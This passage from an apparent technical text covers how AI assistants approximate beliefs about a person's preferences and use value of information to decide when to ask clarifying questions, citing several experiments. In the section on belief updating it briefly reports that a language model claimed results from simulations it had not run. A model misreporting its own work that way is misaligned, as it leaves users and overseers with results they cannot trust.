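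Each step of the walk requires the likelihood of the evidence under a new candidate. If the evidence is behaviour, the agent has to solve the person's planning problem again for that candidate. In the small model of a house, this took half a second per candidate, so a walk of 10,000 steps would take about 83 minutes. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm saves time by starting each planning problem from the solution to the previous one, which is usually almost right because the two utility functions are similar.

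Davis notes in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that this kind of sampling often gives biased or autocorrelated results. Autocorrelation arises because each sample lies close to the one before. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.99, and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, 10,000 steps give only about as much information as 50 independent draws. Bias comes from the starting point. Suppose sentiment and hatred of waste could each explain why an owner keeps box after box, but mixtures of the two explain it badly. A walk that starts at sentiment may take a very long time to reach the other explanation, and until then the samples contain no sign of it.

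A particle method keeps a fixed set of candidate utility functions (particles), each with a weight that the agent updates by Bayes' rule after every observation. If the agent has saved its planning results, updating 1,000 particles takes almost no time, whereas MCMC has to run a new chain whenever the evidence changes.

The weights tend to concentrate on a few particles. If the owner answers five questions and each answer has an 80% chance of being right, a candidate that contradicts all five ends up with 1/1,024 of the weight of one that agrees with all five. Programs usually respond by resampling, which means drawing a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights. This copies the heavy particles and deletes most of the light ones. Bayes' rule cannot bring back a deleted candidate, because it only multiplies the candidate's weight, which is now zero, by a likelihood.

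### Fitting a curve to the posterior

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the most probable utility function. It requires utility functions described by numerical parameters, such as how much the owner cares about clutter or old letters. The agent finds the parameter values with the highest posterior probability, measures how sharply the log of the posterior curves downwards there, and gives the Gaussian the same peak and curvature. With eight parameters, it stores eight coordinates for the peak and 36 variances and covariances. For a neural network with a million parameters, it would need about 500 billion variances and covariances, so designers keep only some of them.

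The Gaussian can be accurate near the peak and badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose the agent wants to know what share of the owner's old boxes she would keep. It starts out considering every share equally likely, then sees her keep one box out of ten. The posterior peaks at 0.1. The exact probability that the share is above 0.4 is 3%, but the Laplace approximation puts it at 0.08%. It also assigns a 15% probability to a negative share. If the posterior has a second peak, the approximation leaves it out.

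Variational inference instead searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, describe an agent that starts each turn with its previous belief b̂_old and chooses the b̂ that maximizes

E_b̂[log P(answer | U)] − KL(b̂ ‖ b̂_old)

The first term is higher when b̂ favours candidates that make the answer likely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises moving away from the old belief. Each update takes about the same amount of computation however long the conversation has lasted.

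Li and colleagues approximated the posterior over utility functions in a film recommender. A simulated user has hidden weights on eight attributes of films. She compares ten pairs of films she has seen, then gets a recommendation from 40 she hasn't. The agent's belief is a mean-field Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent and so needs only 16 numbers, a mean and a variance for each weight. But the user's answers make the weights dependent, which a mean-field belief can't represent. For example, if she prefers a long, funny film to a short, sad one, then learning that she doesn't care about length makes it more likely that she cares about humour.

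In 1,000 test dialogues, this agent recommended the user's favourite unseen film 41% of the time, compared with 56% for an agent that used a near-exact set of particles. The two agents were closer on a score based on how highly the user would rank the recommended film, with 92.9 and 96.5 out of 100 respectively. The agent using the approximation therefore usually recommended a good film, even when it missed the user's favourite.

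Variational inference also tends to be overconfident. Maximizing the formula is the same as minimizing the divergence KL(b̂ ‖ b), where b is the exact update of the old belief. This divergence weights each candidate by its probability under b̂, so ignoring a candidate adds little to it. In the storage room, a belief that gives "keep" no probability has a divergence of only about 0.11. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) measure beliefs with the opposite divergence, KL(b ‖ b̂), because they think discarding a valid hypothesis too early is worse than keeping an invalid one. They raise any zero probability to one in a million to keep the divergence finite. By their measure, the same belief has a divergence of about 1.06, roughly ten times as large.

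### Ensembles and language models

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how highly a person would rate an outcome. To represent uncertainty, a designer can train several on the same human judgments from different random starting points, and treat each as an equally likely candidate utility function. Five networks take five times as much training as one, and the agent has to run all five to score an outcome. The share of networks favouring an act may not match the posterior probability that the act is best. The networks have the same data and usually the same design, so they may all make the same mistake, and the agent would then treat their agreement as certainty. With five equally weighted networks, the agent also can't represent any probability between 0 and 20%.

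Language models can handle candidates that nobody has written down as formulas. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant uses a language model to propose possible intentions and score them as weighted particles. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, ask a model for the probability of each candidate on a list. To predict how an answer would change those probabilities, their program adds a simulated question and answer to the conversation and asks the model again.

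Re-estimating probabilities with the model after each simulated answer avoids a separate updating formula, but successive estimates may not obey Bayes' rule. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1 that the owner wants the papers and raises it to 0.31 after a simulated "keep them", but leaves it at 0.1 after "throw them out". If those answers have probabilities 0.26 and 0.74, the value of asking is 0.26 × 4.6 + 0.74 × 5, or about 4.9. Acting now is worth 5, so the computed VOI is −0.1, which is impossible for a coherent agent. The agent would therefore decline to ask a question that is actually worth 2.6.

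### How errors in belief affect VOI

To see how much harm a poor approximation can do, let d be the total variation distance between the two beliefs. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of candidates:

d = ½ × Σ_U |b̂(U) − b(U)|

Suppose all utilities lie in a range of width M with midpoint c. For any act a, the error in its expected utility is

|Σ_U (b̂(U) − b(U)) × (U(a) − c)| ≤ 2d × M/2 = M·d

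Subtracting c changes nothing, since both beliefs add up to 1, and no utility is more than M/2 away from the midpoint. If the rating of every act is off by at most M·d, then so is the highest rating, which gives

|V(b̂) − V(b)| ≤ M·d

Before hearing an answer, an agent can choose a rule δ that assigns an act to each possible answer. Under candidate U, the rule is worth Σₑ P(e | U) × U(δ(e)). This is an average of utilities, so it lies in the same range of width M. The value of asking is the highest expected utility of any such rule, so by the same argument it is off by at most M·d. The VOI is this value minus V(b), which can also be off by up to M·d, so the VOI is off by at most 2·M·d.

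The second bound holds only if both calculations use the same human model, P(e | U). Both bounds describe the worst case. If b̂ divides probability wrongly between an owner who loves letters and one who loves photographs, d may be large, but the error does no harm if the two owners would agree on the value of every act.

### When the approximation drops a candidate

In the storage room, utilities run from −40 to 10, so M = 50. Suppose the agent drops the candidate under which the owner wants the papers, which had a probability of 0.1. Then d = 0.1, and V can be off by as much as 5. The actual error is 5, because the agent now thinks discarding the papers is worth 10 when it is worth 5. Discarding is best under every remaining candidate, so no answer could change the decision. The agent therefore computes a VOI of zero and never asks, although the question is worth 2.6 and asking it reduces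 utility by 1.

Unsolicited evidence doesn't help either. If the owner says "keep them" and her sister independently says the same, the exact posterior rises from 0.1 to 0.31 and then to 0.64. But the agent's probability stays at zero, and it attributes both answers to faulty memory.

An agent that approximates its posterior by sampling can easily miss a candidate utility function by chance. Suppose it should ask before acting, but represents its belief by five independent draws from a posterior that gives "keep" a probability of 0.1. All five draws miss "keep" in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases, and the agent doesn't ask. It asks only in the 33% of cases where exactly one draw is "keep", which leads it to estimate the probability at 0.2. In the remaining 8%, it overestimates the probability so much that it stores the box without asking.

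The estimated probability of "keep" is right on average, but the estimated VOI is too low, averaging 0.66 instead of 2.6. Because V is convex, random errors in the belief raise its average value, so the agent rates acting now at 7.7 on average instead of 5. The chance of missing "keep" falls below 1% with 44 draws, but a candidate with a probability of 0.01 would need 459.

Losing an unlikely, high-stakes candidate utility function is worse than most errors in a belief, because the agent also loses its reason to ask questions that might correct the error. Li and colleagues observed a simple version of this in a language model they trained to play a word-guessing game. The model wrote down which of 40 words were still possible. In about 2% of games, it wrongly crossed out the secret word or failed to copy it, and then repeated a single guess until it ran out of turns. Its training examples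 came from an agent that never lost the right word, so they never showed how to recover.

### Keeping unlikely candidates

An agent can reduce the risk by sampling each candidate in proportion to its probability times its stakes, meaning the gap in utility between the better and the worse act. In the storage room, the stakes are 6 if the owner doesn't want the papers and 46 if she does. Multiplying by the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 5.4 and 4.6, so the agent draws "keep" 46% of the time. The probability that five draws all miss it is now only 0.05. The agent then divides the weight of each draw by its stakes to correct for the extra sampling. Without that correction, it would treat the probability that she wants the papers as 46% and store the box straight away.

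Davis cites research suggesting that people do something similar, since their tendency to overweight unlikely events with extreme consequences matches the best sampling strategy for certain algorithms with limited resources. The method only works for candidate utility functions the agent can already describe, because it has to know the stakes before it can sample by them.

The agent can cover possibilities it can't describe by reserving some probability for a catch-all, such as "she has a reason to keep this box that isn't on the list". The designer still has to specify each act's utility in that case and how the owner would answer. If the catch-all has the same utilities and answers as the lost candidate, asking is worth its cost of 1 only when the agent reserves at least about 6% for the catch-all. At 5%, the VOI is 0.7, and the agent discards the papers without asking. If the designer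 assigned both acts the same utility under the catch-all, the catch-all would give the agent no reason to ask, however much probability was reserved for it.

The agent can also refresh its particles by regularly proposing new candidates. Filbry and colleagues do this when a language model plays Twenty Questions and the answer can be any animal. The program keeps a shortlist of animals, which it filters and extends after each answer. A new candidate has to be consistent with the whole conversation, so the agent needs some record of what the person has said. Refreshing works best if some proposals don't depend on the current belief, because an agent certain that the owner wants the box gone will mostly think of new reasons to throw it out.

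### How well language models update their beliefs

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models learn a user's preferences from her choices. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one a simulated user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Because there were only 624 possible users, the researchers could build an exact Bayesian agent for comparison. After each round, they tested every model on 100 new sets of flights.

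The exact agent's accuracy rose from 58% after the first round to 81% after the fifth, compared with 33% for random guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and the best of the untrained models, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%. Human participants, who tried the task with 48 of the users, improved from 39% to 47%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that models without specific training often rely on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option.

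Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of each of three smaller models. One learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and the other learned from the exact Bayesian agent's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian agent |
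|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

Training on a Bayesian assistant's educated guesses worked better than training on the answers of an assistant that already knew the user's preferences, probably because the second assistant never shows how to act on partial evidence. The Bayesian training also carried over to other shopping tasks. Gemma recommended hotels, which it had not seen in training, with 66% accuracy after Bayesian training and 37% without it.

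*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of the same trained models to find the source of their remaining errors. The Gemma model trained on the Bayesian agent agreed with that agent's recommendation 84% of the time, and the one trained on correct answers agreed 69% of the time. The researchers then decoded each model's belief about the user and calculated the best flight for that belief. This raised agreement to 86% for the first model and 78% for the second. The model with Bayesian training therefore used its belief well, and most of its remaining error seemed to lie in the belief itself. The other model also failed to use some of the information it had encoded.

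Smaller tests have found specific faults in how untrained models handle evidence. *BED-LLM* (2025), which describes a method for choosing informative questions, reports that models often hold beliefs that contradict the earlier conversation in their prompt. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model ignored its strong prior and gave a hypothesis a probability of 0.51 after seeing new evidence, while an explicit Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. The review *Everything Is Prediction* notes that the order of examples affects models' predictions, which shouldn't happen if the examples are independent. Size seems to help. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared five families of models before any instruction training and found that larger, more capable models were more consistent with the theorem.

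Letting a model reason before it answers makes a bigger difference. Filbry and colleagues invented eight classes of protein and six experiments to tell them apart, and gave the models the prior and all the relevant probabilities. Without reasoning, every model's final answer assigned the correct class at least 0.3 less probability on average than an exact Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact agent's performance. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized the problem but reported results from simulations it hadn't run. Once it could run code, it matched the exact agent.

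These results suggest that a capable model can do much of the calculation if someone supplies the probabilities, but nobody can supply exact probabilities for human behaviour.

It is also unclear how far training in one kind of inference carries over to another. Li and colleagues tested models on recommending films, decoding electronic circuits and guessing words. Models trained on two of these tasks did no better on the third than untrained models. In Qiu and colleagues' work, training did carry over from flights to hotels, perhaps because both tasks were about preferences.

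### Errors that more computation cannot fix

Every method in this section approximates the posterior that follows from an assumed human model. Let b* be the posterior that follows from the correct human model. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

distance(b̂, b*) ≤ distance(b̂, b) + distance(b, b*)

More samples or a more flexible curve can shrink the first term on the right, but more computation doesn't change the second, because b already solves the wrong problem exactly.

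Suppose the agent asks the owner three times about the papers and she says "keep them" each time. If it assumes that her errors are independent, the probability that she wants them rises from 0.1 to 0.88. But if she has mixed up two boxes and is repeating herself, the second and third answers add no information, and the probability should be 0.31. Calculating the posterior exactly would not correct this error, because it comes from the assumption of independence.

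The same problem appeared when Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 real people, who often chose flights that didn't fit the preferences they had stated. The exact Bayesian agent scored each candidate by whether it was compatible with the user's choice. Applied strictly, that rule eliminates the true candidate the first time someone makes a careless choice. The agent's prior was also unrealistic, since it treated all preferences as equally common, while most people like cheap flights. Language models trained to imitate the exact agent did better with real people than the agent did.

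A model of human answers can also assume too much noise. Li and colleagues' film recommender treats answers as slightly random, although its simulated user always answers correctly. It therefore expects to learn something by repeating a question, and wastes 6% of its turns asking about pairs of films the user has already compared.

Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which the error lasts longer. Alice has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last one. Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on her choices, using the usual model of humans as noisily rational. A rational person who cared about the paper would start on the first day, so after six days of delay, the inferred probability that she cared was very low. An agent with this belief would see little point in asking her. When she finished the paper on the final day, the estimate returned almost to its starting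 value, because her behaviour could only be treated as random under the model.

A second model allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring, because it described her better, but it also required the agent to infer how strongly she favours the present. The usual models leave out many things besides procrastination. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, an agent that assumes she knew the opening hours may conclude that she wanted a walk. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* warns that the most common human models all simplify the link between preferences and behaviour, and so may produce systematic errors with real data.

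An agent can predict a person's behaviour well and still misunderstand what she values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong may do worse, in which case an agent that picks the more accurate model would give her more boring tasks. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to what the person values, such as what she does on day 100.

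## Valuing one question at a time

An agent with an approximate posterior still has to decide whether to ask anything, and planning a whole conversation usually takes too much computation. The common shortcut is one-step VOI, which values each question as if the agent had to act right after the answer. The agent repeats the calculation after every answer, so it can still ask many questions.

### The procedure

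Each turn goes as follows:

1. Propose a short list of questions.
2. For each question q, use the human model to predict the probability of every answer under every candidate utility function. Averaging these predictions over the posterior gives the overall probability of each answer.
3. Work out the posterior bₑ that would follow each answer.
4. Find the best act under each bₑ, which gives V(bₑ).
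5. Average these values over the answers and subtract V(b), the value of acting now.
6. Subtract the cost of the question.
7. If the best question has a positive net VOI, ask it, update on the real answer and start again. Otherwise, take the best act under the current belief.

Steps 2 to 5 apply the VOI formula to each question, and step 4 takes most of the computation. With 20 yes/no questions, 1,000 particles and 50 possible acts, the agent scores every act against every particle for each of the 40 question-and-answer pairs. That takes 2 million multiplications, or about two milliseconds at a billion steps per second. Looking ahead ten questions would require scoring the acts after each of about 10¹⁶ possible conversations, which would take more than 16,000 years. If the agent merged conversations that lead to the same posterior, it would still need nearly five days.

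Every step is much slower when a language model does the simulating. In one test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use five hypotheses about what the user wants and up to five candidate questions, and simulate one answer to each question under each hypothesis. This makes up to 25 imagined exchanges per turn, and after each one the program has to revise its belief, draft a response and score it. Looking two questions ahead in the same way would take up to 625 exchanges, and looking three ahead would take up to 15,625.

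### When one answer is not enough

Suppose the agent in the storage room starts with a probability of only 0.02 that the owner wants the papers. Discarding them is then worth 9 and storing them about 4. As before, the owner and her sister each answer correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors.

If the owner says "keep them", the probability rises to 0.075. The agent would store the box only above 0.115, so it would still discard the box. If she says "throw them out", the case for discarding gets stronger. Neither answer changes the decision, so the one-step VOI is zero and the agent doesn't ask, however little effort asking takes.

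But the agent could ask the owner and then, if she says "keep them", ask her sister. A second "keep them" raises the probability to about 0.25, where storing the box is worth 4.5 and discarding it −2.3, so storing it instead of discarding it gains 6.8. Both say "keep them" with probability 0.052, so the plan is worth 0.052 × 6.8, or about 0.35, before costs. The agent needs the second question only 21% of the time, so the plan is worthwhile if each question costs less than about 0.29.

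The one-step calculation can make the agent skip a question whose answer would make a second question worth asking. After the agent hears one "keep them", the VOI of asking the sister is 1.67, more than the 1 it would give up to ask her. But the agent never asks the first question, because it assigns that question no value. The same thing happens at any starting probability between about 0.008 and 0.032, where two answers could change the decision but one could not. Unlikely candidates with high stakes often fall in such a range.

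One-step VOI can also fail when every answer changes the decision. Suppose an agent has to guess which of 100 equally likely animals someone has in mind, and a correct guess is worth 1. Guessing now is worth 0.01. After any yes/no question that splits the list, the agent guesses from the animals that remain, and its chance of being right averages 0.02. The one-step VOI is therefore 0.01 whether the question is "Is it a mammal?" or "Is it a cat?", even though the first is a much better opening question. If each question reduces the payoff by 0.05, the agent doesn't ask any, although seven well-chosen questions would identify the animal and leave a payoff of 0.65.

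If the agent's posterior and human model are correct, then in each of these mistakes it either stops too early or asks the wrong question. It never asks when it should have acted at once. Asking once and then acting is one of the possible plans, so if it beats acting now, the best plan must also beat acting now. An agent that asks too much must therefore have some other fault, such as a wrong belief about the person.

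### Diminishing returns

Choosing the best next item, adding it and repeating is called greedy selection. It works well when each item adds less as the collection grows, a property called submodularity. Let F(A) be the value of a set of questions A. F is submodular if, for any larger set A′ that contains A and any question x outside A′,

F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A) ≥ F(A′ ∪ {x}) − F(A′)

If F also starts at zero and never falls as questions are added, greedy selection of L questions achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of that size. Adding all L questions from the best set to the current set would close the gap to the best value. Because returns diminish, at least one of those questions must close at least 1/L of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After L rounds, at most (1 − 1/L)ᴸ of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e.

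In an earlier paper, *Near-Optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2005), Krause and Guestrin applied this result to expected information gain. They showed that information gain is submodular when the observations are independent given the hidden variables, as a person's answers are in a naive Bayes model. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP.

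Without the independence condition, even information gain can fail to have diminishing returns. Krause and Guestrin give an abstract example that two labelled boxes can illustrate. One box holds letters and the other holds bills, and someone may have swapped the labels. If a swap is as likely as not, an agent that only reads a label learns nothing about what is inside. An agent that only finds out whether someone swapped the labels also learns nothing about the contents. An agent that learns both facts knows what each box holds.

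VOI can break the rule even when the errors are independent. The table compares the two measures in the storage room, starting from a probability of 0.02.

| | Added by the owner's answer | Added by her sister's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.0234 | 0.0221 |
| VOI | 0 | 0.35 |

Any change in the posterior counts towards information gain, because entropy is curved everywhere. V(b) consists of straight lines, so VOI is zero when the same act is best after every possible answer. But an answer can still move the agent's belief closer to the point where two lines meet, and so make the next answer worth more. In the animal game, too, each answer that halves the list doubles the VOI of the next yes/no question, which is 1/k when k animals are left.

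Greedy selection can therefore do very badly. Suppose the agent can ask two of three questions: what the owner thinks of the papers, what the sister thinks of them, and which bin to use. The bin question is worth 0.01, and the agent picks it first because neither of the others has any value on its own. Whichever question it adds next, it ends up with 0.01, less than 3% of the 0.35 it would get from asking the owner and the sister. Krause and Guestrin note in their later paper that the greedy method has no performance guarantee in general.

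*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) describes an earlier attempt to fix this. The agent ranks its questions by one-step VOI, then values the top question alone, the top two together, the top three, and so on. If any of these bundles is worth its cost, the agent asks the top question. In the storage room, if each question costs 0.1, the owner's and sister's answers together cost 0.2 and are worth 0.35, so the agent would ask. The method is less reliable when the agent must choose among several items and each measurement concerns only one of them. The agent always measures the item with the highest one-step value, so it can overlook another item that would be worth measuring several times.

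### Questions that offer a choice

A guarantee is available if the agent shows the person several options and asks which she prefers. Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier studied these choice queries in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010). They compared them with a simpler problem, recommending a set of options from which the person takes the one she likes best. If she always picks correctly, the expected utility of recommending the set S is

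R(S) = Σ_U b(U) × max over x in S of U(x)

A choice query is worth at least this much, because the agent can always give her the option she picked. It might do better by using her answer to find an option outside the set. But then the agent could have included that option in the set, and recommending the new set would be worth at least as much as asking about the old one. The best set to recommend is therefore also the best set to ask about.

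This helps because R is submodular. Suppose the agent has three ideas about the owner and three things it could do with the papers.

| | Tidy owner (0.5) | Sentimental owner (0.3) | Historian (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Put in the attic | 2 | 10 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Give to an archive | 4 | 2 | 10 | 4.6 |

A greedy agent starts with recycling, worth 5. Adding the attic raises the value of the set to 8.8, while adding the archive would raise it to 7.6, so the agent asks, "Shall I recycle these or put them in the attic?" This question has a VOI of 3.8. The archive would add 2.6 to recycling alone but only 1.2 to recycling and the attic together, because the attic would already give the historian a tolerable option.

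An agent with 50 acts can form 230,300 different questions that offer four of them as options, but the greedy method evaluates only 194 sets. If no utility is negative, the question it selects achieves at least 63% of the best possible expected utility. This is weaker than a guarantee about VOI, since much of that utility may be available without asking. The guarantee also covers only one question, so it doesn't show how to plan a conversation.

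The value of a question also depends on how reliable the answer is. At a probability of 0.02, asking the owner to choose between discarding and storing the papers has a VOI of 0.92 if she never errs, and zero if she is right 80% of the time. Viappiani and Boutilier also derive worst-case guarantees for people who make mistakes, but a noisy answer can be too weak to change the decision by itself.

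### Stakes and the price of a question

Dong and colleagues tested one-step VOI in four domains, using the language models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In an animal guessing game with 100 possibilities, a correct answer was worth 1. In a medical game based on real conversations between doctors and patients, the model chose among 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In the third task, the model saw five of a user's earlier flight choices and predicted which of three flights the user would prefer. The fourth task used WebShop, a simulated online shop, with details such as size and colour removed from the shopper's request.

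The alternatives were to ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide when to stop, or continue until the model's self-reported confidence reached a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried several fixed numbers and thresholds and compared the VOI agent with the best of them. The VOI agent needed no such tuning, but someone still had to supply the utilities and the cost of a question.

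They report that VOI matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Here are some of GPT-4.1's results in the two guessing games. The scores combine ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before costs.

| Policy | Animals correct | Diagnoses correct | Score when a question costs 0.01 | Score when it costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 1% | 6% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
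| Stop at 90% confidence | 59% | 65% | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Ask 10 questions | 60% | 78% | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Ask 20 about animals, 10 about illness | 87% | 78% | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| One-step VOI | 76% | 78% | 14.14 | 9.07 |

(The VOI accuracies are for a cost of 0.01. At 0.05, the agent identified 74% of the animals.)

When the penalty for asking was low, VOI did slightly worse than always asking the maximum number of questions, so the count of 18 seems to treat small losses as matches. VOI's main advantage was that the same rule worked well at both penalty levels. The policy of asking 20 questions about animals ranked first when the penalty was low but fell well below the VOI agent when it was higher.

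The VOI agent also took the stakes into account. In one animal game, it stopped after eight questions with 55% confidence and guessed correctly, while the agent that required 90% confidence went on to question 17 and gave the same answer. In one medical case, the confidence-based agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The VOI agent asked four more and correctly diagnosed constipation. Its VOI estimates over the first three turns of this case fell from 0.6 to 0.34 and then rose to 2.15.

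VOI did clearly worst when Dong and colleagues raised the penalty per question further in the guessing games with Gemini. At 0.10 per question, VOI scored 1.38 and the best alternative 2.28. At 0.20, VOI scored −0.96, worse than the 0 it would have earned by asking nothing. Its estimates of the value of asking were probably too high. Short-sightedness can't explain the negative score, since a one-step agent with correct beliefs expects to do at least as well as if it acted at once.

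Results from the animal game also suggest that the model overestimated VOI. An exact one-step agent that considered all 100 animals equally likely would not ask even one question at a price of 0.05, but GPT-4.1 asked more than 11 per game. In the published example, the estimated VOI after one answer was 0.26, while the model, prompted separately, reported 5% confidence in its best guess. If 5% was really the highest probability in its belief, a question answerable by "yes", "no" or "maybe" could raise the chance of a correct guess to at most 0.15 (0.05 for each answer), a gain of 0.10. Overestimating VOI may have helped at low prices by offsetting the short-sightedness of looking only one step ahead, but led to too many questions at high prices.

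Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. The researchers chose the penalty for asking a question themselves and kept it the same for every question, although a real person may find the tenth question much more annoying than the first.

### Comparing VOI with information gain

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their program REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. They use "VoI" for the expected value of acting after an answer, Σₑ P(e) × V(bₑ), so subtracting V(b) gives VOI in the usual sense. In the original storage-room example, where the probability was 0.1, their "VoI" would be 7.6 and the usual VOI 2.6. If acting ends the conversation, both definitions lead to the same decision, because REVOIR asks a question when its "VoI" minus costs exceeds V(b), which is the same as when the net VOI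 is positive.

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. A language model played the user, who had one meaning in mind, and the same model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. Messages carried no penalty up to a set number of words, after which the penalty rose with length.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with an otherwise identical version that maximized expected information gain. VOI would equal expected information gain if the utility of ending with belief b were the logarithm of the probability b gives to the true candidate, because V(b) would then be minus the entropy of b. Expected information gain is therefore the VOI of an agent that cares only about having an accurate belief.

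The table shows results for the small model Llama 3.1 8B when the assistant's answer ended the conversation. ReAct is a common method in which a model reasons briefly before each action, without explicitly calculating VOI.

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, tight word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, loose word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
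| Information gain, tight word limit | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, loose word limit | 9.1 | 0.536 |

With a loose limit, the information-gain version kept asking questions that reduced its uncertainty without improving its answer much. The differences in correctness are small, but the available range is also small, since a model that had seen the right answer and reworded it scored only 0.619. REVOIR's advantage was mostly that it asked fewer questions. A version of ReAct that chose among 20 samples at each step reached 0.564, higher than any REVOIR setting, but it used more than three times as much text as the REVOIR setting that used the most.

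REVOIR gave more correct answers than every version of ReAct, both with the larger Llama 3.1 70B and with GPT-5.4-mini. The information-gain version came close. With GPT-5.4-mini, though, that version and a rule that stopped at a fixed level of uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. More reasoning didn't make ReAct better at deciding when to ask. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly.

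When allowed to reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the problem in another way. It often answered directly by listing several interpretations, such as the Santas from four different productions, and scored higher than all the methods that asked questions. A question adds little when the response already covers every candidate interpretation. However, the scoring didn't penalize length, so it didn't account for the time a user would spend finding the relevant answer.

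### When the user can correct mistakes

The agent can also learn what the owner wants by acting instead of asking. If it puts the box of papers by the front door, the owner may see it and object. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this in the value of acting by adding the expected benefit of trying again after a correction. REVOIR then asks a question only if it is worth more than acting now and perhaps being corrected later. To save computation, the program assumes that the probability of a correction is 1 minus the weight of its most likely hypothesis.

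In a second version of the question-answering test, the simulated user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong. With the loose word limit, Llama 3.1 8B running REVOIR asked 2.6 questions per conversation, down from 5.6, and received 1.3 corrections. The information-gain version asked about as many questions as before and received 1.7 corrections, which raised the combined total from 9.1 to 10.2. With the tight limit, REVOIR asked half as many questions as before, but corrections raised the combined total slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

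This works because a wrong answer to a trivia question wastes only a little of the user's time. An agent that shreds the papers can't learn from the owner's objection in time to save them. REVOIR's calculation can account for irreversible mistakes if its reward model gives them a large enough penalty, but the question-answering test included no such mistakes.

The results also depend on how realistic the simulated users are. In a small check, nine people read some of the conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But of the 18 answers the simulated user rejected, people rejected only eight, so real users might ask for fewer corrections. When people preferred one of two answers, that answer also had the better automatic score in 41 of 57 cases.

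Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also made the simulated user inattentive, so that 20% of replies were remarks like "I don't remember exactly." REVOIR's human model didn't allow for such replies, but REVOIR still gave the most correct answers when the assistant's answer ended the conversation. These replies contain little information, so they mostly waste a turn. A user who confidently gives the wrong answer would be a harder test.

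### Household preferences

The second REVOIR test used ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where an agent prepares breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of a user's relevant preferences that the agent satisfies. All methods below used Llama 3.1 70B. "Familiar" users are those whose profiles appeared in a method's training data or, for REVOIR, in the prompt's examples.

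| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO (fine-tuned to ask) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Told every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences when it had examples, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It did this even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way.

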